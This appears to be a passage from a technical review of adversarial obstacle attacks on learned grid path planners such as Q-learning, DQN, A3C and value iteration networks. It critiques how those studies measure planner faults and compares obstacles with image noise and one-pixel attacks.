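Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the cell where the robot ends up, and $\gamma$ is the discount, as in value iteration. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the score moves towards the new estimate. Unlike value iteration, Q-learning can be used without knowing in advance where each move leads, because the robot observes the result when it makes the move.

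Suppose a robot has practised on the original two-gap map until all its scores are accurate, with a reward of 1 for entering the goal and a discount of 0.9. At (4,3), moving right scores 0.81 and every other move scores 0.656. The table records only how well each move has turned out, not where the obstacles are. If someone now blocks (4,4) and the robot has stopped learning, it will keep trying to move right from (4,3) forever.

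A robot that is still learning will eventually stop trying to move right. Each bump leaves it in the same cell with no reward, which lowers the score for moving right by 5% if $\alpha$ is 0.5. After five bumps, the score is below 0.656 and the robot tries another move. It then needs much more practice, because the scores across the left side of the map still reflect an open upper gap.

The other two planners use neural networks. A DQN trains its network on a record of past moves. A3C trains an "actor", which picks the moves, and a "critic", which estimates the value of each position. In the attack by Chen and colleagues, the A3C robot could sense whether there was an obstacle at its position, which directions were open and whether it had reached its destination, but it never saw the whole map.

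To affect a fully trained robot that senses only its surroundings, an obstacle has to be on the robot's route or right beside it. Blocking a distant cell can change a VIN's values everywhere, but it has no effect on this kind of robot if the robot never goes near that cell.

### Four measures of position for Q-learning

Xiang and colleagues attacked Q-learning on 28 by 28 maps. Like the attack on VINs, their method gives each free cell a score based on its position. Part of the score depends on a "key point" and a line that runs from it, the "key vector". The method combines four measures:

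- how close the cell is to a series of evenly spaced points on the key vector
- how far it is from the key point, counted in rows plus columns
- how far it is from the robot's original path, counted the same way
- the angle at the key point between the direction of the cell and the direction of the goal

Xiang and colleagues found that obstacles were more likely to interfere with the planner if they were on the key vector, near the key point or near the path. The attacker scores each cell with a weighted sum of four measures and keeps the ten highest-scoring cells.

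The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of measurements that vary most across the data. This is an odd way to predict which obstacles will work, because a measure can vary a lot from cell to cell and still have little to do with whether an obstacle there disturbs the robot. A method that learned from both successful and failed obstacles, such as logistic regression, would predict this more directly.

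With the best settings, about 70% of the cells the method picked interfered with the robot's path finding. How much this helps an attacker depends on how often a randomly chosen cell would interfere. The method helps a great deal if that rate is 10%, but adds little if it is 50%.

### Near-ties and sudden changes in a DQN

Bai and colleagues started from the Q-learning attack but also used the scores inside the planner. They looked for two kinds of weak spot.

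One kind of location chosen for obstacles is a near-tie, where the planner's scores for moving right and moving down are close. To find near-ties, the method labels each cell with its best-scoring move and identifies boundary cells, which have a neighbour with a different best move. It then ranks cells by the gap between the scores for right and down, and keeps the boundary cells in the lowest 3%. On a 16 by 16 map, 3% is about eight cells. Comparing right with down makes sense if the goal is below and to the right of the start, but a goal in another corner would call for a different pair of moves.

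The other kind is a cell on the path where the highest score changes sharply from one cell to the next. The method treats the scores along the path as a line in three dimensions, measures the angle between neighbouring segments, and keeps the cells with the top 1% of angles.

Bai and colleagues published details of seven suspected cells on one map, six of which interfered with the robot. The gap between right and down was between 0.02 and 0.46 in those six and 0.70 in the cell that failed, which fits the idea that near-ties are weak spots. The angles were less informative, since the cell that failed had the second-largest angle. Seven cells on one map are too few to settle either point.

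Five of the six successful cells were on the robot's original path. Blocking a cell on the path forces any planner to take another route, whatever the gap between its scores. The sixth cell was off the path, which is better evidence of a weakness in the planner, but it is a single case.

The maps measured only 16 by 16 and 17 by 17 cells. The added obstacle slowed the robot's learning, but with enough training the robot still settled on a path.

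### A barrier across the A3C robot's route

Chen and colleagues used a straight barrier instead of separate cells. They noticed that the barriers that stopped an A3C robot all lay across a band of the map where the critic's values rose fastest towards the goal. They turned this observation into a method for generating barriers on any map:

1. Read the critic's value at every position.
2. Begin at the start and follow the direction in which the value rises fastest, recording the points along the way.
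3. Fit a smooth curve, a polynomial, to these points.
4. Find the existing obstacle nearest to the curve on each side, and draw a parallel curve through each of the two. The space between them is the "gradient band". If there are obstacles on only one side, the edge of the map determines the other limit.
5. Place a barrier across the band at each row and each column.

On an $N$ by $N$ map, this gives $2(N-1)$ altered maps with one barrier each.

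On the two-gap map, the values rise fastest along row 4, so the curve is a straight line from the start to the goal. The nearest obstacles are the wall cells (3,4) and (5,4), which make the band one cell wide, so a barrier across it is a single blocked cell at (4,3), (4,4) or (4,5). With four-direction moves, any of these closes the upper gap and forces a 10-move detour. On a more open map, the barrier usually leaves room to pass at one or both ends, because the obstacle nearest the curve sets the width of the whole band.

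The fitted curve has only one height for each column, so it can't follow a route that doubles back or runs straight up. It would poorly fit the path through the lower gap, which goes down column 2 and up column 6. This is probably a minor problem on maps with randomly placed obstacles and a goal in the opposite corner, but it would matter in a maze.

To test the method, Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 random maps in each of ten sizes. They took a robot trained on the original map, ran it on the altered versions and counted a barrier as successful if the robot failed to arrive or took too long. The table shows four of the ten sizes.

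| Map size | Barriers per map | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 18 | 94.44% |
| 20 by 20 | 38 | 96.59% |
| 50 by 50 | 98 | 94.90% |
| 100 by 100 | 198 | 91.91% |

The 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 maps gave the highest and lowest rates of all ten sizes.

Chen and colleagues also published 16 individual runs on four maps. The robot never reached the goal in 12 of them and arrived late in three, after 85, 94 and 109 seconds. In the remaining run it arrived after 8 seconds, which counted as a failed attack. The attack scores for the three late runs imply a time limit of 30 seconds and a weight of 0.25 for each second over it.

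The score is flawed because a long enough delay can count for more than stopping the robot completely, despite the larger weight on distance from the goal. On one map, the attacker scored 19.75 when the robot arrived after 109 seconds, but 17.27 and 6.00 with two barriers that kept it from arriving. The flaw doesn't affect the success rates, which don't depend on the size of the score.

The barriers that failed were mostly close to the start or the goal, possibly because the robot has learned these areas best. Every practice trip begins at the start, so the robot has tried many moves there. Near the goal, it needs only a few correct moves after passing the barrier.

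Elsewhere along the route, the barrier's exact position seems to have mattered little, because the method places barriers all along the band and more than nine in ten worked. By contrast, the single off-path obstacles chosen by the scoring formula often left a VIN's path unchanged. The A3C robot seems unable to cope with any barrier across its usual route, rather than having a few hidden weak spots.

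A comparison with randomly placed barriers would help to test this and would show whether the attacker needs the critic's values, but the experiment did not include one. The band roughly follows the robot's learned route, so someone who had watched the robot make the trip could probably place barriers almost as well.

### Slower training or a failed robot?

An obstacle can disrupt a robot while it is learning or defeat it afterward. The 2018 attack on A3C defeated a robot that had trained on the original map before it met the barrier. The attack on DQN mainly slowed training.

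In 2021, Chen and colleagues designed an attack on A3C that aims to delay the robot. A barrier makes the robot retrain until it finds a path again. They reported a 95% success rate with a single barrier that was on average 2.95 units long. The robot eventually recovers, so the damage is lost time and computing, which could still be serious in the settings they have in mind, such as warehouses and vehicles that tow aircraft. The attack depends on the robot being set up to retrain when it fails. A robot that couldn't retrain would be stuck, and one that could fall back on A* might hardly be delayed.

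The same distinction complicates a comparison with Q-learning. In 2018, Chen and colleagues observed that a Q-learning robot could get around barriers that stopped A3C, and took this as a sign that the barriers did not seal off the goal. They did not report whether the Q-learning robot kept learning on the altered map. If it did, its success is weak evidence about whether Q-learning is more robust, since an A3C robot might also have found a way around with more practice. If it had stopped learning, it should have got stuck wherever a barrier blocked its learned route, like the robot at (4,3) on the two-gap map.

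Other researchers treat interference with training as a separate kind of attack. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) studies an attacker who changes the rewards, or the effects of moves, while the robot is learning, so that it learns behaviour the attacker has chosen. A longer study, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), includes a navigation task with a Q-learning agent, but its experiments do not show which learning algorithms are most vulnerable. An obstacle changes the effects of moves, so adding one during training is a simple form of this attack. However, the obstacles used against DQN only delayed learning and did not teach the robot a route the attacker had chosen.

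Changing a maze during learning is also a standard classroom exercise. *Worksheet 9* (2019), a university course handout, reproduces a "blocking" experiment from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, in which agents must adapt to a maze that changes after 1,000 steps. One agent got a bonus for trying moves it had not made for a long time, and it did better both before and after the change. An agent's ability to recover from a new obstacle therefore depends partly on how much it still explores.

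### Has the robot learned more than one route?

A robot can reach the goal on the training map without planning, by memorising which way to go in each cell. If it then fails at a barrier, the failure may show only that its memorised directions are out of date.

The memorisation can involve more than an outdated table. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, found that agents can learn to ignore information that they would need if they left their usual route. In one of their grid worlds, the agent observes its column and row, but its best path stays in one row, so it can do perfectly well while ignoring the row number. They then put a diversion sign in the middle of the path, which forced the agent into the other row.

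Suau and colleagues compared two training methods. Agents trained with PPO, which learns only from the agent's current behaviour, did worse and worse on the diverted route once they had settled on a path. Agents trained with DQN still performed optimally because their memory contained trips from many earlier stages of training. When the researchers cut that memory from 100,000 to 10,000 steps in another grid world, the DQN agents began to fail too.

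The sign was not an attack, because nobody had searched for the most harmful place to put it. The diverted route used cells that the agent could have visited during training. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists several other studies that report the same kind of failure when an agent leaves its usual path.

A3C also learns from its current behaviour, so Suau and colleagues' results suggest that it should be more prone to such habits than a DQN with a large memory. This fits the high success rate of the barriers against A3C and the weaker effect on DQN, but the two attacks can't be compared directly because they used different obstacles and maps and measured different outcomes. Q-learning with a table avoids this problem because every cell has its own scores, so the robot can't learn to ignore its row, but the table still holds scores for only one map.

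Training on several maps may not be enough to prevent memorisation. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on randomly generated mazes between 3 and 25 cells wide. The agents saw only the 9 by 9 patch around them, though this was more than the A3C robot could sense. Even after training on 20,000 mazes, they did much better on those mazes than on new ones. A robot trained on a single map is therefore unlikely to find its way around a new barrier.

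Randomness during training helps in some cases. Cobbe and colleagues found that replacing some of an agent's moves in a platform game with random ones improved its performance on new levels more than several standard remedies did. Suau and colleagues found that making 20% of moves random stopped the decline of their PPO agents in one grid world but not in another. Cobbe and colleagues also cite earlier work in which agents memorised individual grid mazes even when they started each trip at a random position.

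*HRM-Agent* (2025) describes a training setup designed to prevent memorisation. Each practice run uses a new maze with ten randomly placed walls and five doors that open and close at random. The researchers use A* to check that a route to the goal exists at least some of the time. There are so many possible mazes that the agent is unlikely to have learned the best path for each, and it has to deal with blocked routes throughout training. A barrier that reliably stopped an agent trained this way would be much better evidence of a weakness in planning than one that stopped an agent that could have memorised its routes.

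The attacks on VINs are more informative in this respect than those on the A3C robot, which had never been trained to handle a changed map. A VIN trains on thousands of maps and performs well on new ones, so when it fails on an altered map, it fails at the task it was trained for.

A delivery robot that never arrives because of a short barrier is a problem for its operator whether it planned badly or only memorised its route. But if memorisation is the cause, a pallet left in the corridor could have the same effect as an attack. The remedy would also be more ordinary, such as training the robot on blocked routes. Chen and colleagues based their defence on retraining the robot with one of the barriers.

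### Is a barrier still a small change?

Chen and colleagues require only that the physical obstacles added to a map confuse the robot. They dropped the condition that the altered map must look normal to a person, and they call such maps "dominant" adversarial examples, in contrast to images with invisible noise.

The barriers in the 2021 attack covered few cells. If one unit is one cell, a barrier of about three cells covers 3% of a 10 by 10 map and 0.03% of a 100 by 100 map. A person would easily notice such a barrier on an otherwise empty map, but not among many other obstacles. If a fifth of the cells on a 28 by 28 map are blocked at random, about a dozen horizontal or vertical lines of three blocked cells will appear by chance, so one more would not stand out.

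The number of blocked cells is also a poor measure of how much harder the trip becomes. On the two-gap map, blocking one cell in the upper gap adds six moves to a four-move trip. In open space, a three-cell barrier centred across a straight path adds only four moves if the robot moves in four directions. If diagonal moves are allowed and count the same as straight ones, and the path is long enough, the barrier adds none. If a robot never arrives after such a minor change, the failure is due to its planner.

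## When does a changed path show a fault in the planner?

After someone adds an obstacle, a robot may change its path because the old route is no longer the best one or because its planner has made a mistake. Most studies of attacks on learned planners did not separate these two causes. In the largest published set of results for VINs, Wang and colleagues (2018) sorted 5,000 pairs of paths by how different they look. Finding the mistakes also requires knowing the length of the shortest path on the altered map, or at least whether the obstacle blocked the old path.

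### Four kinds of outcome

Wang and colleagues took 5,000 random 28 by 28 maps, used the 2017 scoring formula to add one obstacle to each, and ran a VIN on both versions. They write the path on the original map as a list of cells $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and the path on the altered map as $v_1, \dots, v_m$, and define four classes:

- **Unreached:** the two paths end in different cells, so $r_n \neq v_m$.
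- **Fork:** where the paths differ, they are more than four cells apart at some point when measured along a row, and also more than four cells apart at some point when measured down a column.
- **Detour:** where the paths differ, neither distance is ever more than four cells.
- **Unchanged:** the two paths are identical.

In symbols, with $(x_i, y_i)$ a cell of the first path and $(x_j, y_j)$ a cell of the second, a fork requires

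$$\max_{y_i = y_j} |x_i - x_j| > 4 \quad \text{and} \quad \max_{x_i = x_j} |y_i - y_j| > 4$$

The threshold of four is meant for 28 by 28 maps and would have to change with map size. Wang and colleagues counted the first two classes as successful attacks.

| Class | Pairs | Share | Attack counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreached | 1,632 | 32.6% | successful |
| Fork | 204 | 4.1% | successful |
| Detour | 1,076 | 21.5% | failed |
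| Unchanged | 2,088 | 41.8% | failed |

This gives 1,836 successful attacks, or 36.7%. According to the paper's text, most pairs were unreached and "fail to attack VIN", but unchanged pairs are the largest class in its table. This is probably a slip in the text, because the abbreviations for the two classes differ by one letter and only the unchanged pairs were failed attacks.

The formulas don't classify every pair of paths. If the original path runs straight along a row and the new one swings ten rows below it, the paths are far apart when measured along the columns, but there may be no row in which to compare them. Such a pair is neither a fork nor a detour. Since all 5,000 pairs have a class, someone must have decided these cases by eye.

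The rule for paths that don't reach the goal compares the two end cells with each other, not with the goal, so a pair would count as a successful attack if the VIN failed on the original map but reached the goal on the altered one. This was probably rare, since the VIN that Tamar and colleagues trained failed on about 3% of ordinary maps of this size, which would be about 150 maps in 5,000.

### Sorting the pairs automatically

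Wang and colleagues used a program to replace the slow comparison by eye. It first compares the last cells of the two paths to find the unreached pairs, then compares all the cells to find the unchanged ones. It draws each remaining pair on a blank grid, with the original path in red and the parts of the new path that differ in blue. An image classifier then labels each picture as a fork or a detour. In these pictures, a fork encloses an irregular polygon, while a detour looks more like a single line.

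The dataset contained only 204 forks and 1,076 detours, so the researchers added flipped and rotated copies of the fork images to balance the two classes. They trained three kinds of classifier on 70% of the images and tested them on the rest. A support vector machine (SVM), an older method that finds the best boundary between two classes, classified 97% of the test images correctly. A convolutional network classified 76% correctly, and a multilayer perceptron, a simpler neural network, 68%.

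About 84% of the original images were detours, and the researchers seem to have kept that mix in the test set. If so, a program that always answered "detour" would have beaten both neural networks. The SVM did clearly better than such a program, but it decides only about a quarter of all pairs, and the direct comparison decides the rest.

Once the VIN has planned the paths, the program takes 0.22 seconds for 100 pairs, compared with about 300 seconds by eye. At that speed, the whole set would take about 11 seconds. The journal version, *A Training-Based Identification Approach to VIN Adversarial Examples in Path Planning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2021), uses the same combination of direct comparison and image classification.

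The program needs the VIN's path on the original map. A researcher who made both versions of the map has this path and can use the method to measure how well an attack worked. A robot that receives only the altered map doesn't have the path, so the method can't warn it that an attack is under way.

### Correct detours and real mistakes

The bigger problem is that the four classes compare one VIN path with another and don't use the reference cost. On the two-gap map with (4,4) blocked, the correct detour through the lower gap would look like a clear fork to anyone comparing the two paths by eye. If (7,4) is also blocked, even A* fails, and the pair counts as unreached. Both cases count as successful attacks under these rules, although the planner made no mistake.

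Some real faults, though, would count as failed attacks. Suppose the two-gap map is a closed room inside a 28 by 28 map, so the threshold of four applies. Suppose also that the robot can move diagonally and cut corners. With (5,3) blocked, the straight path is still open, so a VIN that switches to the lower gap takes 6 moves when 4 would be enough. Its new path is never more than three rows from the old one, so the pair counts as a detour.

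The opposite error can occur in open space. If the goal is ten columns and five rows away, the robot can make its five diagonal moves at the beginning or at the end. Both paths take ten moves, but they are up to five cells apart, whether measured along the rows or the columns. If an added obstacle makes a VIN switch from one to the other, its path is no longer than before, but the formula still classifies the pair as a fork. Schleich and colleagues note the same problem with accuracy scores for single moves.

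### The off-path argument

For an off-path insertion, a short proof can identify many faults without an exact planner.

Suppose the planner's path $P$ on the original map reached the goal. Let $|P|$ be the length of $P$, and let $C$ and $C'$ be the reference costs of the original and altered maps.

1. The insertion only blocks cells, so every path on the altered map was already possible on the original. The shortest path cannot have become shorter, which means $C' \geq C$.
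2. The insertion leaves every cell of $P$ free, so the robot can still follow $P$. The shortest path is therefore no longer than $P$, which means $C' \leq |P|$.

Together,

$$C \leq C' \leq |P|$$

The goal is still reachable, so a planner that no longer reaches it is at fault. If $P$ was a shortest path, then $|P| = C$ and the reference cost has not changed. Any path longer than $P$ is then longer than necessary, but a different path of the same length is also a shortest path and shows no fault.

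If $P$ was not a shortest path, a new path longer than $P$ is still too long. A new path of the same length as $P$ may also be too long, but then the planner was probably making that mistake before the obstacle was added. A VIN should rarely produce a $P$ that isn't a shortest path. In the tests by Tamar and colleagues, successful paths on 28 by 28 maps averaged 0.086 moves longer than the shortest path. A path that isn't shortest is at least one move too long, so at most about 9% of the successful paths can have been longer than necessary.

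The proof assumes that a move is possible whenever both of its cells are free, and that nearby obstacles don't change its cost. If the robot isn't allowed to cut corners, an obstacle beside a diagonal step can rule out that step without occupying a cell on the path. On a real robot's cost map, driving close to an obstacle may also cost more than driving through open space.

A weaker version holds when the obstacle is inserted on the path. If the robot can get around the obstacle with $b$ extra moves and then rejoin its old path, then $C' \leq |P| + b$. With four-direction moves, one block in the middle of a straight path across open space adds two moves. A planner that returns a path six moves longer is at fault, even though it had to change its route. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to planning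 problems in general. Its method compares a task with and without an obstacle that can be avoided at a known cost, and reports a bug if the obstacle makes the planner's result worse by more than that cost.

There is no such short way around in the upper gap of the two-gap map, and one has to search the map to find out how long the detour is.

### How many of the 5,000 pairs show a fault?

The off-path argument would apply to all of Wang and colleagues' maps if none of the added obstacles blocked the original path. The scoring formula they used should rule out every cell on that path. However, they describe a detour as a path that simply bypasses the additional obstacle, which suggests that some obstacles did block the original path.

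The description may be imprecise. A VIN could swerve away from an obstacle next to its path, which would look like a bypass in a picture. Or some of the obstacles may have blocked the path. In the 2,088 unchanged pairs, the obstacle must be off the path, unless the VIN's path ran straight into it, but the published counts don't show whether the obstacle blocked the path in the other 2,912.

If all the inserted obstacles were off-path and the VIN had reached the goal on every original map, then all 1,632 unreached pairs are planner faults. That would be a serious weakness, because one extra block would have made the VIN fail on about a third of the maps, compared with a normal failure rate of about 3%. Even if some obstacles did block the path, most of these failures are probably still faults, since a single block rarely cuts off the goal on a random map.

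The 1,280 forks and detours are harder to judge without their lengths. Some of the VIN's new paths may be much too long, and others may be as short as the old ones. Under the same assumptions, the obstacle therefore caused a fault on between 32.6% and 58.2% of maps. The published success rate of 36.7% is within this range, but it includes forks that may be harmless and leaves out detours that may be faults.

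Wang and colleagues could easily have determined whether a changed path showed a fault in the planner. They stored every map and path in a database, and an exact planner has at most 784 cells to examine on each map. They would not have needed a new kind of tool, because the VIN's training already depended on shortest paths from an exact planner.

### Three better measures

A test of an added obstacle should report whether the goal is still reachable, the ratio $L'/C'$ of the planner's path length to the reference cost on the altered map, and the change $C' - C$ in reference cost caused by the obstacle. The table gives these measures for the two-gap map with four-direction moves.

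| Blocked | What the robot does | Goal reachable? | $L'/C'$ | $C' - C$ | Planner fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,4) | arrives in 10 moves | yes | 1.0 | 6 | no |
| (4,4) | never arrives | yes | none | 6 | yes |
| (4,4) and (7,4) | never arrives | no | none | none | no |
| (5,3) | arrives in 10 moves | yes | 2.5 | 0 | yes |
| (5,3) | never arrives | yes | none | 0 | yes |

The change in reference cost matters even when the planner is clearly at fault, because VINs do worse on long routes even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues compared a standard VIN with 40 rounds to their highway VIN on ordinary 15 by 15 mazes. The standard VIN succeeded on 98.5% of tasks with shortest paths of up to 30 moves, but on only 69.5% of those with 60 to 100 moves. If an obstacle lengthens the shortest path from 25 moves to 70, a failure may just reflect this weakness on long routes, so a fair comparison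 would be with unaltered maps that have equally long shortest paths. If the reference cost hasn't changed, added distance can't explain the failure.

How much longer a path must be to count as a fault is a matter of choice. Eisenhut and colleagues call any cost above the optimum a bug. A VIN sometimes wastes a move even on ordinary maps, so it makes more sense to compare its $L'/C'$ with the same ratio on the original map. A wasted move also raises the ratio more on short trips, to 1.25 on a 4-move trip but only 1.025 on a 40-move trip.

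In the attack on A3C, an arrival counted as late if the travel time exceeded a fixed limit, so the results don't show how much delay the barrier made unavoidable. An obstacle can delay a robot even when its planner is working correctly, as Szvoren and colleagues found with A*.

### Finding the bad move

These measures show that a trip went wrong but not where. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "bug", an avoidable failure from some starting point, from a "fault", the particular decision that causes it. If a car hits a wall, every moment when a better driver could still have avoided the crash counts as a bug. The fault is the decision after which avoiding the crash was no longer certain. This meaning of "fault" is narrower than "planner fault".

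A robot that gets lost on a grid can usually still reach the goal, because it can turn around. Its bad moves still show up if we calculate the shortest distance to the goal from each cell it visits. With four-direction moves, a good move reduces this distance by one. On the two-gap map with (5,3) blocked, the start is 4 moves from the goal. Moving down to (5,2) first leaves the robot 5 moves away, so that move is a mistake.

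Jain and colleagues also count how many decisions would have to change to avoid the failure. For a VIN, this count could help distinguish the possible causes. A robot misled by one near-tie might need a single correction, whereas one with no information about the goal would probably need many.

### Testing without knowing the right answer

Software testers faced a similar problem long before anyone attacked a VIN. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, noted that it is hard to check whether a program has found the shortest path through a large graph. They proposed running the program again on a related problem whose answer must agree with the first in some way. For instance, if every connection works in both directions, the shortest distance from $x$ to $y$ must equal the shortest distance from $y$ to $x$, even if the program returns a different route each time.

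Swapping the start and the goal would be a useful test for a VIN because it needs no added obstacle. The network calculates values outward from the goal, so the swap requires a completely new calculation, while the correct path length stays the same.

Researchers who test learned policies, the rules by which trained agents choose their actions, have since adopted the idea. *Debugging a Policy* (2022) counts a failure as a bug only if another policy would have done better. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) test for this by making a task easier. In one of their three games, a car drives along a busy highway. If the policy avoids a crash in heavy traffic but crashes after the researchers remove some cars, it must be at fault, because it could have driven as before. They found thousands of such bugs, even in well-trained policies. *Gimitest* (2026),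 a testing tool, applies the same rule to a policy that balances a pole on a cart and finds over 100 bugs.

An attacker makes the map harder by adding obstacles, so a planner's failure on the altered map would not normally prove a fault. It does when the obstacles are all off the planner's original path, because that path is still a solution.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, look for wasted steps instead of failures. In a simulated house, a robot took 367 steps to find a toilet. When the researchers added a stop on the way, it took only 113, so the first route was far from optimal. Across four planning models, an average of 31.9% of tests exposed such a problem. However, a planner that wastes the same number of steps both times can still pass.

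A separate planner avoids that weakness. In *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) run an independent search on every task they give an agent, including a grid with lava tiles. They attribute a failure to the agent if the search finds a safe route, and to the grid's layout if no safe route exists. The search accepts any route that works, so it would distinguish a blocked grid from a planner failure but would not detect an unnecessary detour. Their study excludes adversarial attacks, although the check should work just as well whoever placed the obstacle.

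Exact answers are not available for every task. *Learning from the Test* (2026) trains rival agents and looks for situations where one outperforms the agent under test. This can reveal wasted effort but can't prove that a solution is optimal. On a grid map, this method is unnecessary because A* can compute the exact answer.

### Lessons from other puzzles

The closest parallel to the off-path argument comes from research on neural networks that solve combinatorial problems, where the task is to find the best of a huge number of possible arrangements. Large problems of this kind can take far too long to solve exactly, so Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, looked for changes whose effect on the right answer they could prove in advance.

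One of their problems is Boolean satisfiability (SAT). A SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or not B", and the problem is to decide whether some setting of the variables to true or false makes every clause true. An attacker who knows one such setting can add and remove terms freely, as long as each clause keeps at least one term that the setting makes true. The setting then still solves the formula, just as the old path still works after an obstacle is inserted off the path.

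Their other problem is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Here the attacker adds a city $Z$, and the right answer changes in a predictable way. Let $\omega$ be the distance between two cities, and $P$ and $Q$ two neighbours on the best tour. The new best tour simply visits $Z$ between them if

$$\omega(P,Z) + \omega(Q,Z) - \omega(P,Q) < \omega(A,Z) + \omega(B,Z) - \omega(A,B)$$

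for every other pair of cities $A$ and $B$. The left side is the extra distance, so it plays the same role as the change in reference cost. Geisler and colleagues then measure the "optimality gap", the extra length of the network's tour as a share of the best tour. For a grid planner this would be $L'/C' - 1$.

The damage varied a great deal between networks. NeuroSAT, a network for SAT, recognised fewer than half of solvable formulas after the attack changed 0.2% of their terms, and fewer than 20% after it changed 5%. Random changes had almost no effect. ConvTSP, a network that plans tours, was affected much less. Adding five cities raised its optimality gap to just over 2%, so its tours were still good. Counting only the changed answers would have hidden this difference.

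In image recognition, making a network more robust often makes it less accurate on ordinary images. Geisler and colleagues argue that this trade-off is unnecessary when every altered problem has a definite right answer, because a perfect solver would be both accurate and robust. A* is already such a solver for grid maps.

*Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems* (2024) notes that studies of robustness in combinatorial problems are still rare, and warns that solvers with an additional search stage are hard to compare with those without one. The same applies to comparing a VIN with Neural A*, whose search can make up for poor guidance from the network.

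*Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) shows why a conventional solver is useful for comparison. Its attack lowered the quality scores of both neural and conventional solvers, so a lower score alone could mean that the altered problems had worse solutions available. The gap between the neural solvers and the conventional solver also widened, which is better evidence of a weakness in the neural solvers.

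Other tests change only how a problem is presented. When *Distribution-Aware Programming* (2026) renumbered the points of a graph, solution quality barely changed for seven of the nine solvers it tested. Running times changed more, and a solver could work through the problem differently and still reach an equally good answer. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) rotates routing problems and records how much each solver's optimality gap varies with the angle. The gap of one solver, AM, varied especially strongly in several settings.

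Quarter turns and mirror images of a grid map produce up to eight versions, all with the same reference cost. A VIN learns its weights for each direction from examples, so it may not do equally well on all of them. Running it on all the versions would test this and provide a baseline for the obstacle attacks. If turning a map made a VIN fail about as often as adding a carefully chosen obstacle does, the attacker's choice of cell would matter less than it seems.

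## How does an added obstacle differ from noise in an image?

Noise in an image can consist of thousands of changes, each too faint to see, while an added obstacle is a single visible change that may alter the correct answer. Both can mislead a neural network, but an attacker has to search for them differently, and a mistake is harder to define on a map than in a photograph.

### Noise against game-playing agents

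A standard way to calculate image noise is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. To an image $x$ it adds

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $J$ is the loss, which grows as the network's output moves away from the right answer $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the loss. The method shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss.

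Such small shifts can change the network's output substantially because there are so many of them. If the output were a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights $w_i$, the noise would change it by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, because every shift would move the output in the same direction. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tested the method on agents that play four Atari games. Each agent sees the last four screens as 84 by 84 greyscale images, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A game screen has no correct label, so the researchers treated the agent's preferred move as the right answer and calculated noise that made it less likely. In many cases, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. An 8-bit image cannot store a change this small, because its brightness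 levels are about 0.004 apart, so the attacker would have to alter the numbers on their way into the network.

Huang and colleagues found that noise calculated with one agent also worked on another that had learned the same game separately. It did less damage than noise made for the second agent, and less still if the two had learned with different algorithms, but it lowered scores considerably in most games. The early work on grid planners has few comparable results.

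### A cell cannot be slightly blocked

A VIN adds and multiplies its input values, so it could process a map in which a free cell had a value of 0.001 instead of 0. Such noise might well mislead it. But an ordinary grid map holds only zeros and ones. Wang and colleagues stored their maps in this form, and saving a noisy map that way would erase the noise.

This protection depends on the input format, so it does not apply to every planner. The VIN that planned from photographs of Mars took pixels as input, so image noise could reach it directly. A real robot's cost map is somewhere in between, because its cells hold graded costs.

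Huang and colleagues also tested an image attack that is closer to an obstacle. They kept the total amount of change the same but concentrated it on the pixels with the most influence. An $\epsilon$ of 0.001 adds up to about 28 across the 28,224 pixel values that the agent receives, enough to turn 28 of them from black to white. In one example from the game Pong, the most effective change of this size drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. For the same $\epsilon$, concentrated changes did the most damage. In most cases they also worked nearly as well on an agent trained with a different algorithm as on the agent they were made for. Obstacles might transfer well too, since they are also large changes in a few places, but the Pong results are only indirect evidence.

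In the extreme case, an attack changes only one pixel, to any colour. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) used this attack to change the label of 16.04% of the large photographs they tested. On small 32 by 32 images, the success rate was between 22.6% and 35.2%, depending on the network. It averaged 68.36% on another version of the small images, some of which were already blurred, rotated or otherwise altered.

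In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies and concluded that small images are more vulnerable because each pixel carries more of the meaning. A cell on a grid map carries even more, since one blocked cell is a whole obstacle. They also criticize the field for relying too much on toy benchmarks and measuring success inconsistently, and both criticisms apply equally to the early attacks on grid planners.

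Large changes to cells or pixels make gradients less useful to an attacker. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured this on images. On nine networks for small images, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing one more pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five networks for large photographs, it was between -0.21 and 0.04, so the size of the predicted effect was almost useless.

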